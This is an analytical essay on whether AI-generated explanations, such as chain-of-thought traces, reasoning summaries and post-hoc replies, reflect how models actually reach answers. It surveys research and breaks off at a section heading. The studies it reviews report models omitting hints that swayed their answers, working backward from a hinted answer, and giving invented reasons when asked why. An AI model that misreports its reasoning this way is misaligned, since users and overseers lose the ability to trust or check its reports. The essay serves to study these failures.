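# Is user trust in AI explanations warranted when they are not causally grounded?

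## What counts as an AI explanation, and when is it causally grounded?

An AI explanation is a text or display that an AI product gives its users as an account of how or why it reached an output. Explainable AI, the field that studies these accounts, developed around narrow systems that produced outputs without reasons, such as medical image classifiers, so engineers had to build the explanations separately. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate fluent reasons alongside almost any answer. Whether those reasons deserve trust depends partly on how the model produced them, which users usually cannot see.

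Researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had arrived at that, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the one, add the tens. The researchers had also traced part of the computation inside the model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two routes running in parallel. One approximates the total as somewhere near 92, and the other determines that the last digit is 5, which together give 95 without any carrying.

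Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had no such examples to copy for the calculation itself, so it developed its own method during training. If that is right, the reply about carrying does not depend on how the model calculated the sum. A model that added in columns, or one that had memorised the result, would very likely have given the same reply.

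An explanation is *causally grounded* when its content depends on the process that produced the answer, so that a different process would have led to a different explanation.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the untraced part could include a carrying step. However, the researchers can test the steps they do find by altering them. On a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. This evidence comes from the model's internal computation rather than from what the model writes about itself.

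### What users see

The reply about carrying is an example of a *transparency feature*, which is any part of an AI product that its makers present as showing how or why the product reached an output. Several other kinds are in common use.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace states Pythagoras' theorem, uses it to calculate the third side as 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. Developers have models write such traces mainly because doing so often improves the answers, and the fact that people can read them is a by-product.

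A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text written from the trace. Many products show it instead of the trace. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification generated after the answer is fixed, like the one about carrying, and it can come from a different model than the answer did. In a user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), the answers came from DeepSeek R1, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments for them. A model given only the question and the answer can argue well for the answer, but its argument cannot vary with how the answer was produced.

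Older methods of explainable AI produce displays instead of prose. A feature-importance display marks the parts of an input that weighed most in the output, often as a heat map over an image. One well-known technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, splits the model's prediction into a sum of contributions from the parts of the input. Software calculates these displays from the model itself, which gives them some causal grounding by construction. However, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that most of the experiments in the original work on layer-wise relevance propagation showed that its pictures looked right to people, not that they were accurate. Many chat products attach source citations to their claims. These links show the user where to check a claim, but they do not by themselves establish that the model drew the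 claim from there.

Which of these a user sees depends on the model's developer, and as of November 2026 the large American companies keep the raw trace to themselves. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, and it returns a summary only if the application developer requests one. In a sample from its documentation, the question is what the capital of France is. The summary is several first-person sentences about wanting to be brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, while the answer is a single plain sentence. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. The exception is gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those who host it can pass on the raw text.

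Anthropic's practice is similar, but stricter by default. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw trace, and the newest Claude models return an empty field unless the developer requests a summary. A different model writes that summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic states that summarisation preserves the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this because they receive the trace only in encrypted form.

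Google also offers "thought summaries". *Gemini thinking* describes them as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts that give insight into its internal reasoning. Developers receive them on request. The Japanese guide, *Gemini の思考*, warns that a summary can be empty, as with some image content.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the exception among the four because it makes R1's full traces available, which is why Palod and colleagues could use real traces in their study. That evidence concerns only R1, not the company's later models.

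These rules all apply to the interfaces on which other companies build products, and each product can show the summary or leave it out. Someone who opens the "thinking" panel of a product built on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's hosted models is reading, at best, a summary of the model's reasoning text, which itself may or may not describe the model's computation.

### Grounded, used, faithful

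Three properties of explanations tend to be confused. *Causal grounding* concerns how the process that produces the answer affects the explanation's text. A text is *causally used* when the model draws on it in producing its answer, so that changing the text would change the answer. An explanation is *faithful* when it correctly states the factors that made a difference to the output, however it came to do so.

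| Example | Grounded (process shapes text) | Causally used (text shapes answer) | Faithful (text matches process) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace works out the triangle's third side as 13 cm, and the model adds that 13 to reach 30 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trace stores intermediate results in a private code, which the model decodes as it goes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A summary correctly condenses a faithful trace | Yes | No | Yes |
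| A summary correctly condenses a misleading trace | Yes | No | No |
| A program adds in columns, and a separate component prints a textbook sentence about carrying | No | No | Yes, by luck |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by its two parallel routes and generates a reply about carrying | No | No | No |

The last row of the table describes an observation, and the other rows are illustrations. The table leaves out text that shapes the answer but does not come from the model's own process, such as reasoning that a researcher pastes into a trace to see what happens. Ordinary users do not encounter such text.

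A trace that plainly improves the answer may still fail as an explanation, mainly because the model may use the text differently from how a person would read it, as with the private code in the table. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you entered the room. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would soon start leaving notes for yourself. You might do several calculations in your head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. You would need the notes to solve the problem, but a stranger who read them could still get your method wrong.

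A language model works under a similar constraint. It generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $M$ is the model, each cycle takes the whole sequence so far and adds a token to the end:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining end to end. Only the sequence passes from one cycle to the next (models do store some intermediate values to save time, but they could recompute these from the tokens). The trace therefore carries the state of the computation, and changing it changes the computation that follows. So the trace is causally used, but that doesn't make it a description of what happened within each cycle.

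Levy and colleagues make the gap visible with a simpler machine, one that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. Each number comes from the earlier ones by the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

To compute the sixth number, 42, the machine writes down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and it needs all of them. Few people would call this list an explanation of how it got 42, because the list leaves out the rule. Now suppose the machine adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its board shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and it still reports 42 after a last subtraction. The written numbers play the same role in the computation as before, but anyone who takes them at face value will misread every one.

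The example also shows that grounding comes in degrees. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 depends on which sequence the machine computed but not on which formula it used, since any correct formula for the Catalan numbers gives the same list. A text can therefore help a user distinguish between some of the processes that might have produced an answer but not others, and which distinctions matter depends on what the user wants to know.

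The argument shows only that reasoning tokens can be unfaithful. Levy and colleagues go further and say that they are not a faithful explanation, which is too strong as a claim about every trace. When Anthropic asked a Claude model for the square root of 0.64, the trace mentioned taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal features that represented that step. How often traces are faithful is an empirical question, which the next section takes up.

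Conversely, an explanation can be faithful even though the model never used it. Suppose a program refuses every loan application below a certain income and then prints "income below the threshold". The printed sentence is correct, although it played no part in the refusal. It is also causally grounded if the program takes it from the rule it applied, because a different rule would then have led to a different sentence. An explanation is not wrong merely because it comes after the decision, though this literature often uses "post-hoc" pejoratively. The nearest equivalent in current chat products is an accurate reasoning summary, which cannot influence the answer but can still report a faithful trace correctly.

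A causally grounded explanation can still be unfaithful. Anthropic's researchers also gave the model a cosine that it could not readily compute, together with a hint about the final answer, and the model worked backwards from the hint. As Barez and colleagues retell the case, the hint was 4, and the model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A different hint led to different steps, so the process did shape the text. But the text read like a forward calculation, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the answer came from the steps rather than the steps from the hinted answer. A careful summary of the trace would repeat that error.

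### Plausible explanations and the four conditions

An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished this from faithfulness, and Levy and colleagues apply the distinction to traces: a trace may show a valid path to the solution without showing the path the model took. The reply about carrying is very plausible because its arithmetic is correct, it reaches the right answer, and most readers would have done the sum that way. An accurate reply would say that one part of the system estimated the sum at about 92 while another computed that the last digit was 5, and many people would find that odd.

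Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further, into four conditions that a trace should meet:

- *Causal relevance.* Each step should matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was idle.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion should rest on the stated reasoning and not on something else. In the triangle example, suppose the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 makes 32. A model might copy that line and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint, and the theorem it recites would then not be its reason for the answer.
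- *Completeness.* The trace should disclose every factor that was critical to the answer.
- *Soundness.* The steps should follow proper standards of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or, in a legal setting, the law.

Barez and colleagues call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. That seems right. If a model divides where it should multiply and its trace shows the division, the trace is faithful to a bad process and useful to anyone who wants to catch the mistake. Relevance and dependence test whether the text shaped the answer, which is causal use. They suit traces, which are the paper's subject, but they would rule out accurate post-hoc explanations like the loan program's sentence. For explanations in general, completeness comes closest to what faithfulness means here, provided that what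 the text states is also true.

Barez and colleagues treat the reply about carrying as a failure of the completeness condition, because it leaves out the memorised shortcuts that the model used, and they describe such explanations as lossy rather than false. That looks too lenient, because the reply also describes a carry that appears nowhere in what the researchers traced. The reply also could not have been relevant to the answer in their sense, whatever its content, because the model had already answered before anyone asked it to explain.

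An explanation can be causally grounded without reporting everything. A faithful account, as Barez and colleagues define it, may be an idealised causal model of the computation that keeps the parts that made the difference and drops the rest. Mattioli and colleagues point out that a model's full specification together with its training data would completely explain its decisions, but no one could understand it. Any explanation people can understand therefore has to leave things out. Mattioli and colleagues add that explanations are almost never unique, because the same output has many true accounts, depending for instance on which alternative the user has in mind ("why this diagnosis and not that one?"). So we can't fault a summary just for being short or for choosing different points from another summary. The earlier remark about a guess near 92 and a final 5 leaves out nearly all of the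 computation, but as far as anyone has been able to trace, it is still a fair account of how the model got to 95. An explanation may leave out a great deal, but it misreports the computation if it omits factors that changed the outcome.

### What a user may be trusting

Someone who is reassured by the reply about carrying could be trusting any of several things. They could trust the answer, that 36 + 59 is 95. They could trust the explanation, that the model really did carry a one. Most broadly, they could trust that the system is transparent, so that users can see in the workings it shows them if something odd went into an answer.

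In the example, the user is right to trust the answer but not the explanation. The reverse can happen when a faithful trace shows that the model was guessing, which gives the user good reason to believe the trace and doubt the answer. Trust in the system as transparent is the broadest kind, because it extends to answers the user has not yet seen. Even several good explanations give it little support, yet people easily come to trust systems this way. Barez and colleagues argue that people inappropriately judge models to be trustworthy partners in decision-making because they perceive the traces as faithful.

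Studies also differ in what they measure. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct. This measures trust in answers. A low figure would be desirable, but it would not show whether participants accurately understood how the model worked.

*Trust* is an attitude, a readiness to take a system's output as good. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting an output or acting on it, and *overreliance* is accepting outputs that are wrong. Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. It is *warranted* when it results from the system's trustworthiness and would change if that trustworthiness changed.

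Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose a model is very reliable at two-digit sums, and a user believes its answer of 95 because the explanation sounds like what a teacher would say. The user's confidence is about as high as it should be, but it is based on an explanation that would most likely have read the same if the model had got the sum wrong.

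## How far do current explanations reflect what produced the answer?

Reading an explanation closely does not show whether it would have been different if the model had reached its answer another way, so researchers have to run experiments. They add a hint to the question and check whether the explanation mentions it, or they edit the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. Some also compare the explanation with measurements from inside the model. Results vary widely, partly because models differ and partly because research teams disagree on what to count.

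### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models argued for it in detail.

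The test works because the experimenters can ask the same question with and without the hint. If adding the hint changes the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out a factor that affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. They planted six kinds of hint and counted only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that traces often rationalise an answer the model reached for other reasons.

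In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Young first recorded each model's answers to 498 questions without a hint, then added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. That left 10,276 cases across five kinds of written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. Overall, 69.7% of traces did. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had almost no relation to model size.

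How often the traces acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. When the prompt claimed that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 79.4% of the traces acknowledged it. The figure was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for ordinary users, because the hints they give are more like the two that were acknowledged less often. They often state an opinion or refer to an earlier answer, and very rarely supply a stolen answer key.

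DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. Both figures come from tests with misleading hints. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The 74.8% and 39% figures therefore don't show how often R1's traces mention what influenced an answer in general.

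Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a lower figure from 9,154 trials run on eleven models in December 2025. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. But the trials counted include some in which the model ignored the hint. In one of Mehta's examples, a question asks what GDP stands for, and a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. This omission does not make the explanation unfaithful, because the tag did not affect the answer.

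Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. This evidence is not enough to support Mehta's conclusion that the omission was deliberate. The question is leading, as Mehta concedes, and a model can confirm that a prompt contains a hint by processing the prompt again, so its reply does not establish what happened while it was working out its first answer.

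Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the measured rate to 100%. It also produced reports of hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Some of those reports may be artefacts, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" without any human check, and a reply stating that there are no hints contains that word. The other cost is harder to explain away. In a separate comparison the instruction went with a fall in accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models followed the misleading hint in 53.2% of trials instead of 29.5%. (Mehta did not use the same questions in each condition, so part of the difference may come from the questions.)

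### Editing the trace

The opposite approach keeps the question fixed and changes the reasoning. An experimenter can cut a reasoning trace off halfway, insert a mistake, paraphrase it, or replace all of it with dots, and have the model answer from the result. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered text had little effect on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced several of these tests, using Claude models. Its main finding, as Young summarises it, was that the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

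Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30% and 60% of open models' reasoning steps had minimal causal impact on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem without planting hints. Traces for ordinary mathematics problems sometimes contain an error that is later fixed without acknowledgement. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the triangle from the previous section: a trace might calculate the third side as 16 cm, never correct it, and later add 13 cm to reach the right perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. Readers can detect this kind of failure by checking the steps against each other,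 unlike the influence of a hint that the trace doesn't mention.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves little doubt that text in a reasoning trace can determine a model's answer. The researchers asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein appeared in over 99% of the ordinary answers. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, phrased as the model's own thought, saying that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. A more extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason. Across 50 such queries, the expected name survived the extreme sentence in only about 8% of the two Qwen models' answers and 26% of DeepSeek R1's. These lists have no correct answer, which probably makes them easy to sway, and the inserted sentence was close to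 a command.

The two sets of results are compatible if the trace is working storage, like the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' analogy. A note on the whiteboard only has to contain what the next ten seconds of work require. Some notes are crucial and others are never used again, but they look the same. Levy and colleagues also describe a version of their Catalan-number machine that works out two numbers in each cycle and writes down only the second, so half of its intermediate results are never recorded. They add that some training methods score only the final answer. Such training favours traces that help produce high-scoring answers, whether or not they describe the computation.

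### When the user asks why

Most people who want an explanation ask for one, as Hao and colleagues did. After a model had given its altered list, they asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They counted a reply as disclosure if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
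| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other replies usually gave a different reason. A common one was that the list prioritised scientists whose contributions fell mainly in the 20th century, which doesn't explain leaving out Einstein, since his did too.

R1's disclosure figures are probably too low, because the 30,000 follow-up questions appear to cover every altered trace, including those where the model still named Einstein. With the plausible reason, R1 kept the expected name in 43.6% of its answers, so disclosure among the answers that did change could be as high as 63%. The correction is small for the Qwen models.

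Hao and colleagues write that models "conceal" the influence, and report that internal patterns associated with deception were active during these replies. The gap between the two columns supports a more modest reading. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason in most cases, so it could evidently recover what the trace contained. The reason in the extreme sentence was less acceptable, and a model trained to produce agreeable answers would tend not to repeat that it hates humans. On this reading, the reply depends at least as much on what makes a good answer to "why?" as on what happened, as with the reply about carrying in the 36 + 59 example.

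Answers disclose even less than traces do. Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers below them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case, with such words in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option and did not ask for an explanation. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

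### Comparing the text with the computation

Both of the main approaches infer the model's reasoning from inputs and outputs. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it more directly in five small open models. They had each model answer a question immediately, then again with a reasoning trace in place. In both runs, they used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. They identified the features active in both runs at the point where the model gave its answer, removed them from the immediate run, and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell.

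The fall was large, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. This suggests that the reasoned answer and the immediate answer relied on many of the same internal features. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted how much the overlap mattered. When overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median effect was 54%, close to chance. Some of the features that drove the answer also had no counterpart in the wording of the trace.

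Wang and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but it does not check any sentence in a trace against the computation. It also covers only questions on which the two runs gave the same answer, so it leaves out cases where reasoning changed the result. It does show that even internal resemblance between two processes is weak evidence about causes until someone intervenes. Anthropic's tracing of 36 + 59 comes closer to comparing an explanation's content directly with the computation, but it covers only one prompt at a time.

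### Does silence about a hint prove unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the field has read too much into hint tests. They agree that traces often leave out a hint that changed the answer, which happened in at least 80% of such cases in their own experiments with three small models. But they argue that a model's computation runs through many parts at once, so writing it as a single line of text means leaving things out. A trace that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete and still report other parts of the reasoning correctly.

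To support this, they ran other tests on the traces that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had mattered, so they counted it as faithful. In many settings more than 20% of the traces were faithful by this measure, and in one setting 60% were. In another test, they adjusted the model's parameters until it had unlearned the content of a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

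They also asked whether a hint would turn up if the model had more chances to mention it. For each question they generated 128 traces and kept the $n$ whose answer had switched to the hinted one. If $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ traces includes at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the average runs over questions. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the figure for one model, gemma-3-4b, climbed to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in formatting or in metadata tags, extra samples made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

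The repeated sampling is the weakest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. The chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint goes up with $k$ whatever the cause. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces, purely at random, would reach about 0.89 at $k = 16$, while one that almost never mentioned it would stay flat. A user also normally sees only one trace. Zaman and Srivastava report that when their automatic judge found a mention, it was right only 36% of the time, and that it caught only 31% of real mentions. They repeated the two earlier tests on traces that contained no hint words, and the results held. They do not report a similar check for the repeated sampling, where false alarms would accumulate as $k$ grows.

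Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two routes. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

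The direct effect is how much the hint changes the answer when the trace is unchanged. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint from the question but pastes in the trace that the model wrote after seeing it. If the hinted answer still becomes more likely, the hint affected the answer through the trace. This happened with the professor hint for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. For metadata tags, which give the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect.

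The analysis therefore shows that the model uses these traces to reach its answer, but not that the traces are faithful. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the argument then makes B more likely. The trace passes on the professor's influence without any mention of it, so a user who reads it will believe that the argument came from the subject matter. Testing faithfulness by replacing the trace with dots has the same limitation, since the machine that adds 10 to its numbers would also pass.

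Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation can omit a hint and still be largely accurate, and that training models merely to mention planted hints is a poor way to improve explanations. Their argument has less force when the omitted factor decided the outcome. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk, which is true, but the objection is about how to recognise unfaithfulness in the first place. A better reply is that the hint tests by Chen, Young, and Zaman and Srivastava count only cases in which the answer changed with the hint. A user who wants to know why the model chose B rather than A needs to know what changed its answer. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions either, since the traces that left out the hint in Chen and colleagues' study tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

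### How the scoring changes the figure

Researchers who agree that mentions matter must still decide what counts as one. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in three ways. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. When a panel of three language models voted on the traces the search had missed, the total rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, produced the 69.7% given earlier.

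| What the hint claimed | Word search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A metadata tag gives B as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key shows B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor hint accounts for much of the disagreement. In 883 cases the search and panel found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened twice. In a trace, the model might mention that a professor favours B, then argue from the facts of the question and settle on B. Whether that is an honest report depends on what the reader needs. It is enough for a reader who only wants to be warned that an outside opinion was present, but it may mislead one who wants to know why the model chose B.

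The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. Young did not have people label the cases, so there is no independent standard for judging which method was more accurate. Comparing the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the 89.9% for the best open model therefore cannot show that one company's traces are more faithful than another's.

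Researchers can also shift the figure by choosing which answers to score. Some studies look only at questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what this does to tests that edit the reasoning. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the original answer was correct. The gap between the rate among correct answers and the rate among all answers is

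$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

The covariance is positive when a model is more likely to respond properly to the edit on problems it answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and responds properly to the edit on 60 of those 80 but on only 5 of the other 20. Its score is 75% if only the problems it got right are counted, and 65% if all 100 are.

Pan and Pan tested four model deployments on arithmetic problems, where a program can calculate the right response to every edit, and found a positive gap between correct and wrong answers in all four. For GLM-5.3 the gap was 7.4 percentage points. Variation in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of that gap, which suggests that part of it arises because harder problems lead to both more wrong answers and less accurate traces. Whether the gap is as large outside arithmetic is an open question.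 If it is, studies restricted to correct answers make traces look better than they are, because they leave out the wrong answers, where a user most needs an accurate explanation.

### What survives

In *Lie to Me*'s data, more than one in six hint-driven answers have no acknowledgement of the hint in the trace under the most generous scoring method, and three in ten have none under the strictest. Under every scoring method, reasoning models' traces sometimes reveal such influences, contrary to what one might have concluded from the 2023 results, but they do not always mention the important ones. A user can therefore treat a mention of an influence as worth following up, but cannot treat the lack of a mention as proof that the influence was absent.

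It is harder to say how often the explanations in the most popular products go wrong. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their traces are not public, and Young tested only open ones. Mehta included closed models and recorded a mention of the hint in 2.0% of GPT-5.2's ordinary trials, but OpenAI does not expose that model's raw trace, so the figure describes only the text returned by the company's interface. Several researchers also cautioned in Quanta Magazine that negative results from small open models may not carry over to the latest products.

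The same article shows how loosely people use the term "chain of thought" for what the public sees. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry, and OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta that the company had released the chain of thought for anyone to read. According to the article, however, OpenAI had published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another of the company's models.

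## What do readers take an explanation to show?

A mathematician who reads the rewritten summary of OpenAI's geometry proof can check whether the argument holds. The summary cannot settle whether the model found the proof that way, but it is easy to slide from one question to the other. Spelled out, the reader's inference runs roughly like this:

1. The text is coherent, and it ends at the answer.
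2. It reads like a record of someone thinking.
3. So the system reached its answer this way.
4. So the system is open to inspection, and users would notice if something odd had gone into an answer.
5. So the answer deserves more credence.

Readers can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is coherent and whether it resembles thinking. Reading can sometimes rule out an account of how the system reached its answer, but it cannot confirm one, because that is a question about causes. A trace that calculates a side as 16 cm and later adds 13 cm cannot be a complete account. The reply about carrying in 36 + 59 has no such flaw, yet it misdescribes what the researchers traced. The belief that the system is open to inspection needs even more support, because it covers answers the user has not seen yet.

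Extra credence in the answer is a special case, because a reader who can check the argument may have good reason to accept it regardless of what produced the text. That reason comes from the argument, not from insight into the system.

The workshop paper *Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes inferring cause from coherence as replacing causality with "discursive coherence". Its claim that traces are necessarily non-causal is too strong, because in the cosine example a different hint led the model to write different steps.

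Coherence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train for it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek then trained the model further on curated English examples. By their account, the traces became easier to read, but accuracy fell and nobody measured any gain in the validity of the steps.

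### What users see in a "thinking" panel

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people about a chatbot that gave advice on a habit and on a difficult feeling. About a third of them received only the advice. The others first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, with a statement that the chatbot aimed either to be empathetic or to rely on expert knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same prompt in every group. It wrote the panel text from a separate prompt, which asked for the chatbot's values and intentions, not the content of its reply. The panel therefore did not show how the model arrived at the advice.

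Many participants still took the panel to show how the chatbot arrived at its reply. One appreciated "seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". Another wrote that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem". A third complained that the panel had led them to expect a more personal answer than they got, which makes sense only if they thought the panel shaped the reply. But some participants found the sympathy fake, and one was irritated by the wait.

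Participants who saw the expertise panel rated the chatbot 71.6 on a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", against 61.7 for those who saw no panel. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. Only one of the scale's four items mentions trust, while the others concern whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. The panel text was also not the only difference between the groups. Only participants with a panel had to wait five seconds, and some took the pause itself as a sign of care. The researchers also introduced the word "thinking" themselves when they asked participants how they felt while the chatbot was "thinking". The comments therefore show that people readily accept this description of the panel, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

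Many interfaces also show status labels such as "reflecting", "planning" and "evaluating" in place of the trace, as Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. Each label names something a person does, so a user who takes it literally already believes that the text below it records thinking. The wording of that text can add to the impression. According to *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), signs of hesitation or consideration encourage users to imagine an inner dialogue. Layout can have the same effect. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) presents identical reasoning text in a plain panel like ChatGPT's and in a thought bubble, so if the thought bubble seems more human, the difference comes from the design.

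Seeing a system as a thinker does not by itself give people a reason to believe it. Lack and colleagues note that people regard one another as thinkers but would not ask most of their acquaintances to calculate a drug dose. They argue, without an experiment of their own, that human-like cues make deference possible, but that users defer only if they also consider the system more competent than themselves.

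### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

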